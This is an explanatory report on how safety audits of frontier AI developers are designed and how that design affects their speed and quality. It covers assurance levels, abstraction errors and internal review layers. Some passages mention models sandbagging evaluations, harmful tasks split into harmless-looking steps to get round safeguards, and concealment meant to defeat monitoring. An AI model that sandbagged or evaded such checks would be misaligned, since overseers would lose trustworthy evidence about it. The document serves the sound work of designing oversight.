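# Safety audits of frontier AI developers: how their design affects speed and quality

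## What a safety audit is, and how its speed and quality are measured

A safety audit of a frontier AI developer is an independent examination of the company's safety claims, AI systems and working practices. Auditors use non-public information and state a conclusion at the end. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for such audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. As the best models improve, a company whose models do not improve will eventually stop meeting this definition.

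Developers already publish a good deal about safety, including policies and "system cards", which are reports on a model's properties and risks that usually come out with the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that an outsider who reads them all still cannot tell the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds outside the test, or whether someone softened a bad finding. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon would itself help that person. Companies also use some models only internally and never release them to the public.

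Testing a released product from outside is of limited help. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the guardrails on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits can keep testers from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. Such testing also happens only after the model has been released. The company has all the facts, but it also has a stake in the result, because the people who test a model work for the same management that wants to release it.

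### One claim, checked in different ways

A release gate is a decision point that a model must pass before training continues or the company deploys it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that internal teams usually assess the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. If the model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum says, the developer has to decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable for further training or deployment.

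An evaluation is a test or analysis of what a model, system or organisation does, judged against a criterion. For example, an evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and compare its score with the level at which the company's policy requires extra safeguards. The score describes the model's performance but doesn't show whether anyone looked at the result before the launch.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. A verifier would ask for the record of the gate decision, compare its results with the raw test logs, and confirm that customers are using the same model that the company tested. A claim can pass all these checks even if the gate is badly designed. For example, a company could truthfully announce that its model passed, even if it had set the threshold so high that no model could fail.

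An audit combines the two and ends in a conclusion. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. Auditors of the release gate would verify that the company followed it and also judge the gate itself by asking whether the threshold makes sense, whether the tests were hard enough to draw out the model's real abilities, and whether managers granted exceptions. If the company has written a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use), the auditors can check each step of the argument and the evidence for it.

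Audits differ a lot in their assurance level, which is how much confidence a conclusion is supposed to give, in view of the auditors' access, time and methods. Brundage and colleagues offer several sample conclusions. A modest one is that three weeks of testing through an API (a programming interface for querying the model) found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A stronger one is that the auditors reproduced the company's own capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed the release gate.

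Certification is more formal, but not necessarily more thorough. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) uses the ISO definition of certification as attestation by a third party. A certifier would declare that the release gate meets a published standard, and customers could rely on the certificate without following the reasoning. However, Krywko reports in the article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that there is no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. A certificate for a release gate would therefore rest today on whatever criteria the certifier chose.

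Who does the checking also matters. An internal audit function sits inside the company, checks its controls and reports to the board rather than to the teams it checks. Its staff would treat the release gate as a standing control and ask whether every model of the past year went through it, and whether anyone bypassed it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for such a function partly because internal auditors have unrestricted access to internal information, so they can investigate more deeply and for longer than most external auditors. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. These positions are compatible, because an internal auditor may well know more about the gate than any outsider but still be unable to convince a sceptic.

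External auditors have the opposite problem. One proposed remedy is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. Krywko reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded assessors with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

The terminology is not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examinations of the technology alone and "assurance" for those that also cover the company's processes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluations" for work that gathers evidence on a developer's claims, some of which is verification as defined above. It is therefore safer to compare audits by what the auditors did than by what they called the work.

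### From scope to report

An audit starts with scoping, when the auditors and the company agree which risks, systems and period to cover and which criteria to apply. The company then arranges access, which may range from querying the model to reading decision logs and interviewing staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no better than none if the auditors have nobody to ask: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Next, the auditors collect evidence by running tests, reading records and talking to those involved. They compare this evidence with the criteria, write up findings and draw a conclusion from them. The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors or supply missing context. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document these comments, because a company could otherwise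 use this stage to negotiate the conclusion. ISO also asks auditors to report any unresolved disagreement. The final report gives the scope, assurance level, conclusion and reasoning, often in a full version for the board and a redacted one for the public.

A senior auditor will probably read the draft and may send it back. This is a review layer, a stage at which a person or group can pass, return or stop a piece of work. Developers have their own review layers before a release, and the effect of several in a row needs separate treatment.

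### Measuring speed

Turnaround time is the time from the start of an audit to its conclusion, and staff-hours are the hours auditors work on it. Turnaround time can be much longer than the work itself takes. For example, a team of five can do 400 staff-hours of work in two working weeks. If the company also needs three weeks to arrange access and one to comment on the draft, and a senior reviewer holds the draft for another week, the turnaround time is seven weeks, and doubling the team would only reduce it to six.

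Figures for audit speed can easily leave out waiting time. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on the working papers of financial audits, compares the agents' running times with estimates of how long human auditors take. The human estimates exclude waiting for clients and outside confirmations, as well as senior review and the rework that follows from it. The auditors who reviewed the agents' output thought that the weaker papers would need more correction and more time to fix, so work that starts with a quick first draft can still take longer overall.

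Throughput is the number of audits of a given depth that auditors complete in a period. It can be high even when each audit is slow. For example, a team's audits might each take 20 weeks, with two weeks of work and 18 of waiting. If the team works on other audits during the waits, it can start a new one every two weeks and, after the first 20 weeks, finish 26 a year, with about ten open at any time. A team that takes only four weeks per audit but does one at a time finishes 13 a year.

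The backlog is the number of requested audits that nobody has started. If the team that finishes 26 audits a year receives 30 requests a year, its backlog grows by four a year. Its turnaround time stays at 20 weeks because it is measured from the start of each audit, even though companies wait longer and longer for their audits to begin. Anyone quoting a turnaround time should therefore say what starting point it is measured from.

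The definition of throughput includes the phrase "of a given depth" because auditors can always complete more audits by doing less in each. The published figures on AI testing mostly concern the testing window, the time for which outsiders had the model. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reported that some testers were getting days where they used to get weeks, often through a single connection that was shared with other testers and had a usage cap. These shorter windows don't mean that auditing is getting faster. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that the windows are short because access is voluntary and testers have to keep the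 companies' goodwill. Longer windows also have drawbacks, since they tie up the developer's staff and can conflict with its release schedule.

### Measuring quality

The detection rate is the share of real problems that an audit finds. The false alarm rate is the share of sound systems or releases that auditors wrongly flag. Neither figure means much alone, since an auditor who flagged every release would have a detection rate of 100%. Charnock and colleagues expect more access and time to improve both rates, because evaluators could re-run tests, repair faulty ones and better understand what they were examining. Their reasoning is plausible, but they did not measure the effect.

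Detection rates are hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the real problems. Researchers can address this with an auditing game, an experiment in which they plant a known flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it. Outside such experiments, they often measure agreement between auditors instead. In *PASTA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI documentation against laws, three human experts scored the same material. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.59 for how serious a violation was and 0.64 for whether a rule was relevant, so even experts reading the same documents differ noticeably. Agreement is also only a partial substitute for a detection rate, because three auditors can all miss the same problem.

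For someone who has to act on an audit, the most useful measure is informativeness: how far the conclusion should change that person's estimate of the risk. It follows from the detection and false alarm rates by Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10% of releases are unsafe before anyone audits them, and that an audit passes 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Its detection rate is then 70% and its false alarm rate 10%. Out of 1,000 releases, 900 are safe and 810 of these pass; 100 are unsafe and 30 of these pass. So 840 releases pass, of which 30 are unsafe:

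P(unsafe | pass) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.03 / 0.84 ≈ 3.6%

A pass lowers the estimated risk that a release is unsafe from 10% to about 3.6%. Of the 160 releases that fail, 70 are unsafe, so a fail raises the estimate to about 44%. The table compares this audit with others, all invented and all starting from the same 10%.

| Audit | Safe releases that pass | Unsafe releases that pass | Chance of "unsafe" after a pass | Chance of "unsafe" after a fail |
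|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 30% | 3.6% | 44% |
| A more searching audit | 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| A lenient audit | 99% | 80% | 8.2% | 69% |
| An audit that passes everything | 100% | 100% | 10% | (no release fails) |

An audit that passes everything doesn't change the estimate of how safe a developer is, however many staff-hours went into it. When a lenient audit does occasionally fail a developer, the fail is strong evidence of a problem, but its passes, which companies will want to advertise, are very little evidence of safety.

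In practice, readers have to guess these percentages from the auditors' access, methods and independence, which is hard when the report leaves those out. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of published AI evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI has since listed what it thinks an assessment should disclose, including the exact system tested, the methods used to draw out its capabilities and the checks on the results. Disclosing these details makes it easier to judge how much to trust a pass, even if the audit itself is no different.

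The quality of an audit also depends on how long its conclusions stay accurate. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it applies to, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those change. Findings about slow-moving matters such as governance stay accurate longer, and for these they suggest a deep review once or twice a year. An audit's speed therefore affects its quality. If an audit takes eight weeks and the developer replaces the model after six, the conclusion is out of date by the time the audit ends, however high its detection rate was.

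An audit's design may affect its speed (turnaround time and throughput) and its quality (detection rate). As of October 2026, no study found has measured both across different designs of audit for AI developers, though a few come close. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compared auditing with and without help from AI agents, but its auditors were students probing an AI system's answers, and they had no company to examine. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) measured only how closely the compliance judgements of ten AI models agreed with those of human experts. *FinancialAuditBench* reports both times and pass rates, but for financial audit tasks. The evidence on how design affects audits of AI developers is therefore mostly indirect, and much of it comes from theory and other industries.

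## Proposed designs for external audits

The most detailed design for external audits of frontier AI developers is the one that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, and to cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing AI systems on purpose
- systems behaving in ways that nobody intended
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model
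- harms that emerge from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every case except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. It deliberately leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

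For each risk, the auditors would examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for all its computing power may have trained a model the auditors don't know about.

### Four ways to miss the larger picture

An audit can be accurate about the product it examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

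Portfolio blindness means treating a company's most visible model as typical of its other models. For example, auditors might correctly find that a public chatbot has good safeguards, while the company's staff use an internal model with much broader permissions that nobody outside the company has examined.

Configuration drift happens when the system changes after the audit. For example, if auditors test a model behind a strict output filter and the company relaxes the filter a month later, the audit no longer describes the system customers use, even though the model is the same.

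A system can be unsafe even if each of its components is safe. Brundage and colleagues call this non-compositional safety. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in a chat window but help with the same task when a program splits it into many steps that each look harmless.

The last form, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company might protect its public API well but leave the storage for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditors had tested.

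The quickest kind of audit, a few weeks of testing one product through an API, is exposed to all four errors. Avoiding them takes longer because auditors have to look at more systems, talk to more people and come back later.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they try to catch most concealment. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control, and its conclusions should hold even if a well-resourced company tries hard to cheat.

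The table uses three terms for access to a model. With black-box access, auditors can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and inner workings, and grey-box access lies in between. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
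| Access to systems | Black-box access to several versions; safety filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; weights, training data and deployment settings |
| Access to the organisation | Organisation chart, written statements, a few internal documents, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff from several functions | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Full access for several independently chosen teams; short-notice inspections |
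| Methods | Private tests, limited red-teaming, document review, interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, research on the models' inner workings | Hardware checks, cryptographic records, attacks on the monitoring itself, bounties for whistleblowers |
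| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
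| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring; compromised hardware supply chains | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
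| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness (January 2026 estimate) | Available already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to these costs and show no calculation. If the figures are roughly right, $6 million would pay for 10 to 20 audits at AAL-1 but at most six at AAL-2, so someone with a fixed budget has to choose between deeper audits and more of them. Automation might lower the costs, though Brundage and colleagues think auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

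An audit also takes work from the developer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions managers' time, staff interviews and lawyers' oversight of document releases. Some of this work is the same however narrow the audit is, so it is a greater burden on smaller companies. A review takes longer if the relevant information is scattered across teams. To save time, the paper suggests appointing one person to deal with the reviewers, involving lawyers early and running an internal review beforehand.

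The rows on what each level can detect are also expectations. Brundage and colleagues give no detection rates or false alarm rates, so readers can't yet work out how much a pass at AAL-2 should lower their estimate of the risk. The levels are more useful for showing what an audit did not check. For example, AAL-1 means that the auditors did not rule out concealment.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. As a near-term goal, they recommend AAL-2 for the most advanced companies, which might be defined as those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

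### Was AAL-2 ready by mid-2026?

The estimate for AAL-2 depended on standard methods and better procedures for protecting companies' intellectual property. On the available evidence, the field had not fully met either condition by October 2026.

Governments have made some progress on methods. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. Its publication doesn't mean that evaluators have agreed on common methods, and Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

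On intellectual property, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) only recommends what an access agreement should contain, including confidentiality terms, limits on taking copies off site, and rules for storing and deleting evaluators' notes. The paper also notes that evaluators may not be able to predict all the access they will need, but that a company that grants new access too quickly may expose sensitive systems. The two sides may therefore have to negotiate again during the audit, which probably slows it down. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly, and they want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

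Technology may eventually make some of this negotiation unnecessary. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on a secure computing environment where evaluators can test a model without either side revealing confidential information to the other. When Brundage and colleagues wrote about it, it had worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

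A developer and an auditor could still agree privately on AAL-2 access, but AAL-2 was not a routine service by mid-2026.

### What the auditors do

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down their questions, measures and success criteria before they see any results. Otherwise the auditors could, perhaps without noticing, change the criteria to fit what they found.

The auditors then run private tests, such as checking whether the model can write working code for a cyberattack. The company must not see the questions, because it could train the model to handle them well without making it safer in general. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditors' consent. Auditors can also hide canary data, such as unusual strings of text, in the material. If a later model can complete one of these strings, it was probably trained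 on the test.

From AAL-2 upwards, auditors also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors usually choose results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. If a company reports that its model fell just short of a dangerous level of skill, a small error in the test could reverse that conclusion. The Forum says that repeating tests often reveals mistakes in the original code, biased scoring, or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. However, assessors need a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. Models also give somewhat different answers each time, so a small difference between two runs doesn't prove that the company made a mistake.

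Red-teaming is less structured. The attackers adapt as they learn how the system responds, so they can find weaknesses that nobody thought to write a test for. They do a limited amount of red-teaming at AAL-1 and much more at AAL-2.

Auditors also test the model with its safeguards removed, sometimes using a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. This shows what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard. If the unprotected model can't help with a cyberattack, the quality of the filters matters less. If it can, the company's safety claim depends on the filters, and the auditors should attack those hardest. A low score may also be misleading, because the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold. At AAL-2, the auditors would check for this partly by examining the model's internals.

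Auditors would also use a statistical signature to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. For example, they could give both systems the same thousand prompts and compare the patterns in the answers. Brundage and colleagues think such methods may reveal significant changes to a model's weights, but they note that little research exists on detecting other changes, such as new filters or standing instructions.

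Alongside these tests, the auditors compare the company's policies with its release checklists and decision records, and ask staff how decisions are really made. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements or stand to gain from a launch. The researchers therefore suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews.

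### How often to audit, and what to report

Brundage and colleagues propose dividing audit work according to how fast the things being audited change. A deep review once or twice a year would cover safety culture, general security and governance. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as filter settings and the model's behaviour through the API, and would alert the auditors when any of it moved outside agreed limits.

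If an audit's conclusions are to lapse when their conditions change, someone has to decide how big a change must be to cancel them. Developers update their systems so often that a conclusion cancelled by every small update would hardly ever be valid, but if only a new model cancelled it, the company could relax a filter and keep its good result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this yet. They ask companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, and auditors not to overreact to them.

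The audit report would give the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. It would also recommend how to fix problems and, as far as confidentiality allows, document the evidence and analysis. The auditors would state any reservations about their conclusions, and anything they left out and why, for example because the company denied access. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

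### Narrower proposals

Other designs from 2025 are narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes practices that its member developers use or are considering. It covers external assessments of models and their safeguards, and excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. Homewood and colleagues want reviewers to check whether a company follows its safety framework, which is its policy for managing catastrophic risks. They do not address whether the framework is good enough.

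AEF-1 is a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's launch event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 covers matters such as disclosing the evaluators' identities, access and any conflicts of interest.

Suppose a developer's policy is to test every model for hacking ability and hold back any that scores too high. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, assessors might repeat the tests or examine whether they measure real hacking ability rather than puzzle-solving. The reviewers Homewood and colleagues propose would check that the developer held back the models that scored too high. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to ask whether the threshold makes sense and whether the developer left any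 internal models untested.

An audit with a narrow scope can still be slow, because safety frameworks are often vague. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a framework that says the company "may" consult outside experts before a decision. It is hard for a reviewer to tell whether the company has kept a commitment like that. One solution is to turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one, but writing the list takes time. Without it, the reviewers may have to report that they couldn't determine whether the company complied.

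The proposals also give auditors different amounts of freedom. Brundage and colleagues, citing AEF-1, want auditors to choose their own measures, ways of drawing out a model's abilities and criteria for success, and to be able to change the scope if they find something unexpected. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths the developers think most useful. It supports letting assessors use their own methods in what it calls robustness assessments, while in its confirmatory assessments they check work the developer has already done. Checking that work can show that a company ran its tests badly, but is less likely to reveal a danger the company never thought to test for.

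Brundage and colleagues want the public version of the report to include a statement from the auditors that it is a fair summary, and in some cases they want regulators to see the full version. They also want evaluators to disclose any limits on what they may publish, in line with AEF-1. Homewood and colleagues would let companies choose how much to disclose, from announcing only that a review took place to publishing a summary report and sharing detailed results privately with key stakeholders. The bare announcement would give outsiders almost no information about safety, since it would read the same whether the company had passed or failed.

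According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its Canadian counterpart has argued for disclosing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details such as data on biological weapons or working techniques for bypassing safeguards.

Some of these designs share authors, so their agreement is only partly independent. Miles Brundage also co-wrote AEF-1 and the paper by Homewood and colleagues, and Aidan Homewood co-wrote AEF-1. The Frontier Model Forum's report comes from a separate group, but that group's members are the companies being assessed.

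### Can such audits keep up with new models?

Recent release dates suggest that AAL-1 audits are just fast enough to keep up with new models and that AAL-2 audits are too slow. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). A three-week AAL-1 audit of Fable 5.1 that started on its release day would have finished on the day Opus 5.5 came out.

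Fable and Opus are separate lines of models, so Opus 5.5 didn't make an audit of Fable 5.1 obsolete. The gap within the Opus line was longer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, reported results for Opus 5 on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*), about two months before Opus 5.5 launched. An audit of a few weeks would fit in that gap if the company arranged access promptly. A three-month AAL-2 audit that began on 24 July would have ended on 24 October, a month after Opus 5.5 launched. These are only a few releases by one company, and other developers may have longer gaps.

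An audit conclusion that comes after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it, but it can still be useful. Customers may keep using the model after the next one comes out, and a finding about how the company makes release decisions may apply to the next model too. For an audit to inform the release decision, the company would have to delay the launch or let the auditors start on an unfinished version. The finished version might then behave differently from the one they audited, which is again the problem of configuration drift.

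Higher assurance levels seem to give more confidence, but Brundage and colleagues accept that they also take more time and money. They argue that a lower level is enough where a mistaken conclusion would do less harm. They also want to spread the work out. Auditors who already know a company's governance from an annual review don't have to study it again before each launch. At AAL-3, auditors would be present all the time and would review training runs and releases as they happened, so they wouldn't have to negotiate access and learn how the company works for every new model.

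This answer is convincing for governance but less so for the models. Each new model needs new tests, red-teaming takes time even for auditors who know the company well, and nobody has yet shown that AAL-3 works in practice. If it does, a higher assurance level may not always mean a longer delay for each release. AAL-2 could be the slowest, because its auditors need months of evidence but lack the permanent presence that would let them gather it before a release.

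Homewood and colleagues propose separating the review from the release, which would avoid much of the delay. Even their most comprehensive review would take place once every 12 months, and the company would postpone certain actions only if the reviewers found that it was breaking its framework in key areas. A company that followed its framework would not have to wait for the reviewers at each launch, but it could release several models before anyone outside the company checked how it had handled them.

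## Review layers and documents inside the developer

People inside the company have usually reviewed its models before external auditors arrive, and the auditors work largely from the documents those people wrote. Large companies often organise their internal checks by the "three lines" model. The first line is the teams that own a risk because they build or run what causes it. The second is specialists who oversee those teams, for example by setting rules and questioning decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sums up the first line's role as making decisions and the second's as giving advice and challenge.

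### Following one release through the layers

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and its policy requires extra safeguards for any model that could substantially help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have used similar policies.

The evaluation team gives the model hacking tasks and writes a capability report covering the results, the methods it used to draw out the model's abilities, and any known weaknesses in the tests. The safeguards team reads this report to find out what it has to protect against. It then writes a safeguards report on the filters and monitoring, and on how well they held up under attack. Both teams belong to the first line, as does the product team that wants to launch.

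A separate risk team, in the second line, reads both reports. It might send the capability report back because the evaluators gave the model only one attempt at each task, when a real attacker could try a hundred times. Once satisfied, the team writes a recommendation, for example to go ahead with the release once monitoring is running. The recommendation may rest on a safety case. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers typically argue in safety cases for frontier AI that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

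A senior executive reads the recommendation and signs a record of the decision, the reasons for it, and any conditions. If the executive overrules the risk team, they should explain why in the record.

Months later, the internal auditors pick this release from a list of the year's launches. They start from the decision record and check whether monitoring was running on launch day and whether the risk team had seen the final test results or only a draft. Their report goes to the board and names a responsible manager for each problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez and colleagues, gives an invented example of a finding in which the company's logs held too little of the relevant conversations to explain an incident, because routine deletion had removed key data before anyone investigated.

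The risk team and the executive can each delay the launch. A later section covers how several such layers in a row affect speed and detection. Internal auditors who examine a launch afterwards don't delay it, but they also can't stop a bad release, so their findings can only improve the next one.

### Designing an internal audit function

A company that wants internal audits has to decide what the auditors examine, who they are, how often they audit and what information they can access.

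They could examine the models, the systems around the models, or the company's governance. A model-level audit might test whether the hacking evaluations reflect what the model can really do. A system-level audit would check whether access controls, logging and incident response work in live operation. A governance-level audit would ask whether the right people made the release decision with the right information. Gomez and colleagues rate these options as follows:

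| Scope | How fast conclusions go out of date | Cost | Friction with deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | High: models and ways of attacking them change quickly | High: needs scarce specialists and repeated tests | High: can directly hold up a release |
| Systems | Medium: logging and access controls change more slowly | Medium: ordinary IT and security audit skills carry over | Medium: affects important infrastructure, but mostly outside the release process |
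| Governance | Low: decision-making structures rarely change | Low: established methods and few special tools | Low: adds procedures and reporting |
| All three | Low: one layer can compensate for another | High: needs several kinds of expertise | Medium: the company can stagger the work |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. Most are plausible, but the "low" rating for how fast a combined audit goes out of date is doubtful, because the audit still includes the model tests, which go out of date as quickly as they would on their own.

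The cheaper audits can also miss the most serious problems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. A governance audit limited to the paperwork could have passed the company. System-level audits can establish whether a developer would notice someone getting round its safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

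In-house auditors know the company and can study sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outsourced team is faster to set up and looks more independent, but it needs access to the company's secrets, and its firm may also be selling consulting services to the company. A company can change arrangements as it grows, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced to largely in-house internal audit between 2018 and 2024.

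Gomez and colleagues lean towards a shared arrangement, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff plans the work and brings in outside specialists. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which Brundage and colleagues count as an external audit. This difference in classification matters less than it seems, because neither label specifies how much of the evidence METR saw for itself.

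Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major frontier models are released roughly 110 days apart, so about three releases could fall between two annual audits. Quarterly audits would be more current, but each can take several weeks and occupies staff who also have safety work. A rapid review of one urgent matter takes six to eight weeks, which would fit between releases but gives only limited assurance. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether logging is switched on, but someone has to check the software too.

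The paper's sample audit plan allows 100 days for auditing the hacking evaluations, 100 for the safety filters and 80 for incident response. If these are days of one auditor's time, a team of five would need about 11 weeks for all three.

On access, Gomez and colleagues use four tiers of information, which they take from Homewood and colleagues:

- structural, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes
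- procedural, such as internal procedures and evaluation methods
- operational, such as interviews, incident records and walkthroughs of how staff do a task
- technical, such as model weights, system logs and evaluation results

Structural and procedural information mostly describes what the company intends to do, so auditors need operational information to check whether it does. At Boeing, for example, audits connected with the 737 MAX aircraft found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Auditors need technical information to judge the models themselves, but this information could do the most damage if it leaked. A company can reduce that risk by limiting what auditors see and for how long, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors with no technical access should claim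 only limited assurance.

### What three developers have in place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its main document is the Risk Report, which covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The report sets out test results, safeguards, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each release, and adds a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model.

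Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The draft and feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of implementing the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then send the report, the feedback and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing its risks with those from other companies' models.

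The Responsible Scaling Officer is hard to place in the three lines because the same person oversees compliance with the policy and approves deployments. Stelling and colleagues raised this problem about an earlier version of the policy. Anthropic also names no internal audit function. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy but doesn't specify who will do them. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

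Anthropic's history also offers some direct evidence of how deadlines affect quality. Its first policy required comprehensive evaluations every three months. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round three days late and that the delay produced better evaluations. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This account is believable, but Anthropic benefits from a looser deadline and doesn't compare results from before and after the change.

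In July 2026 Anthropic began allowing its Risk Reports to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. It expects this to make thorough reports easier to write. But because the reports are six months apart, a reader could be relying on information that is about seven months old.

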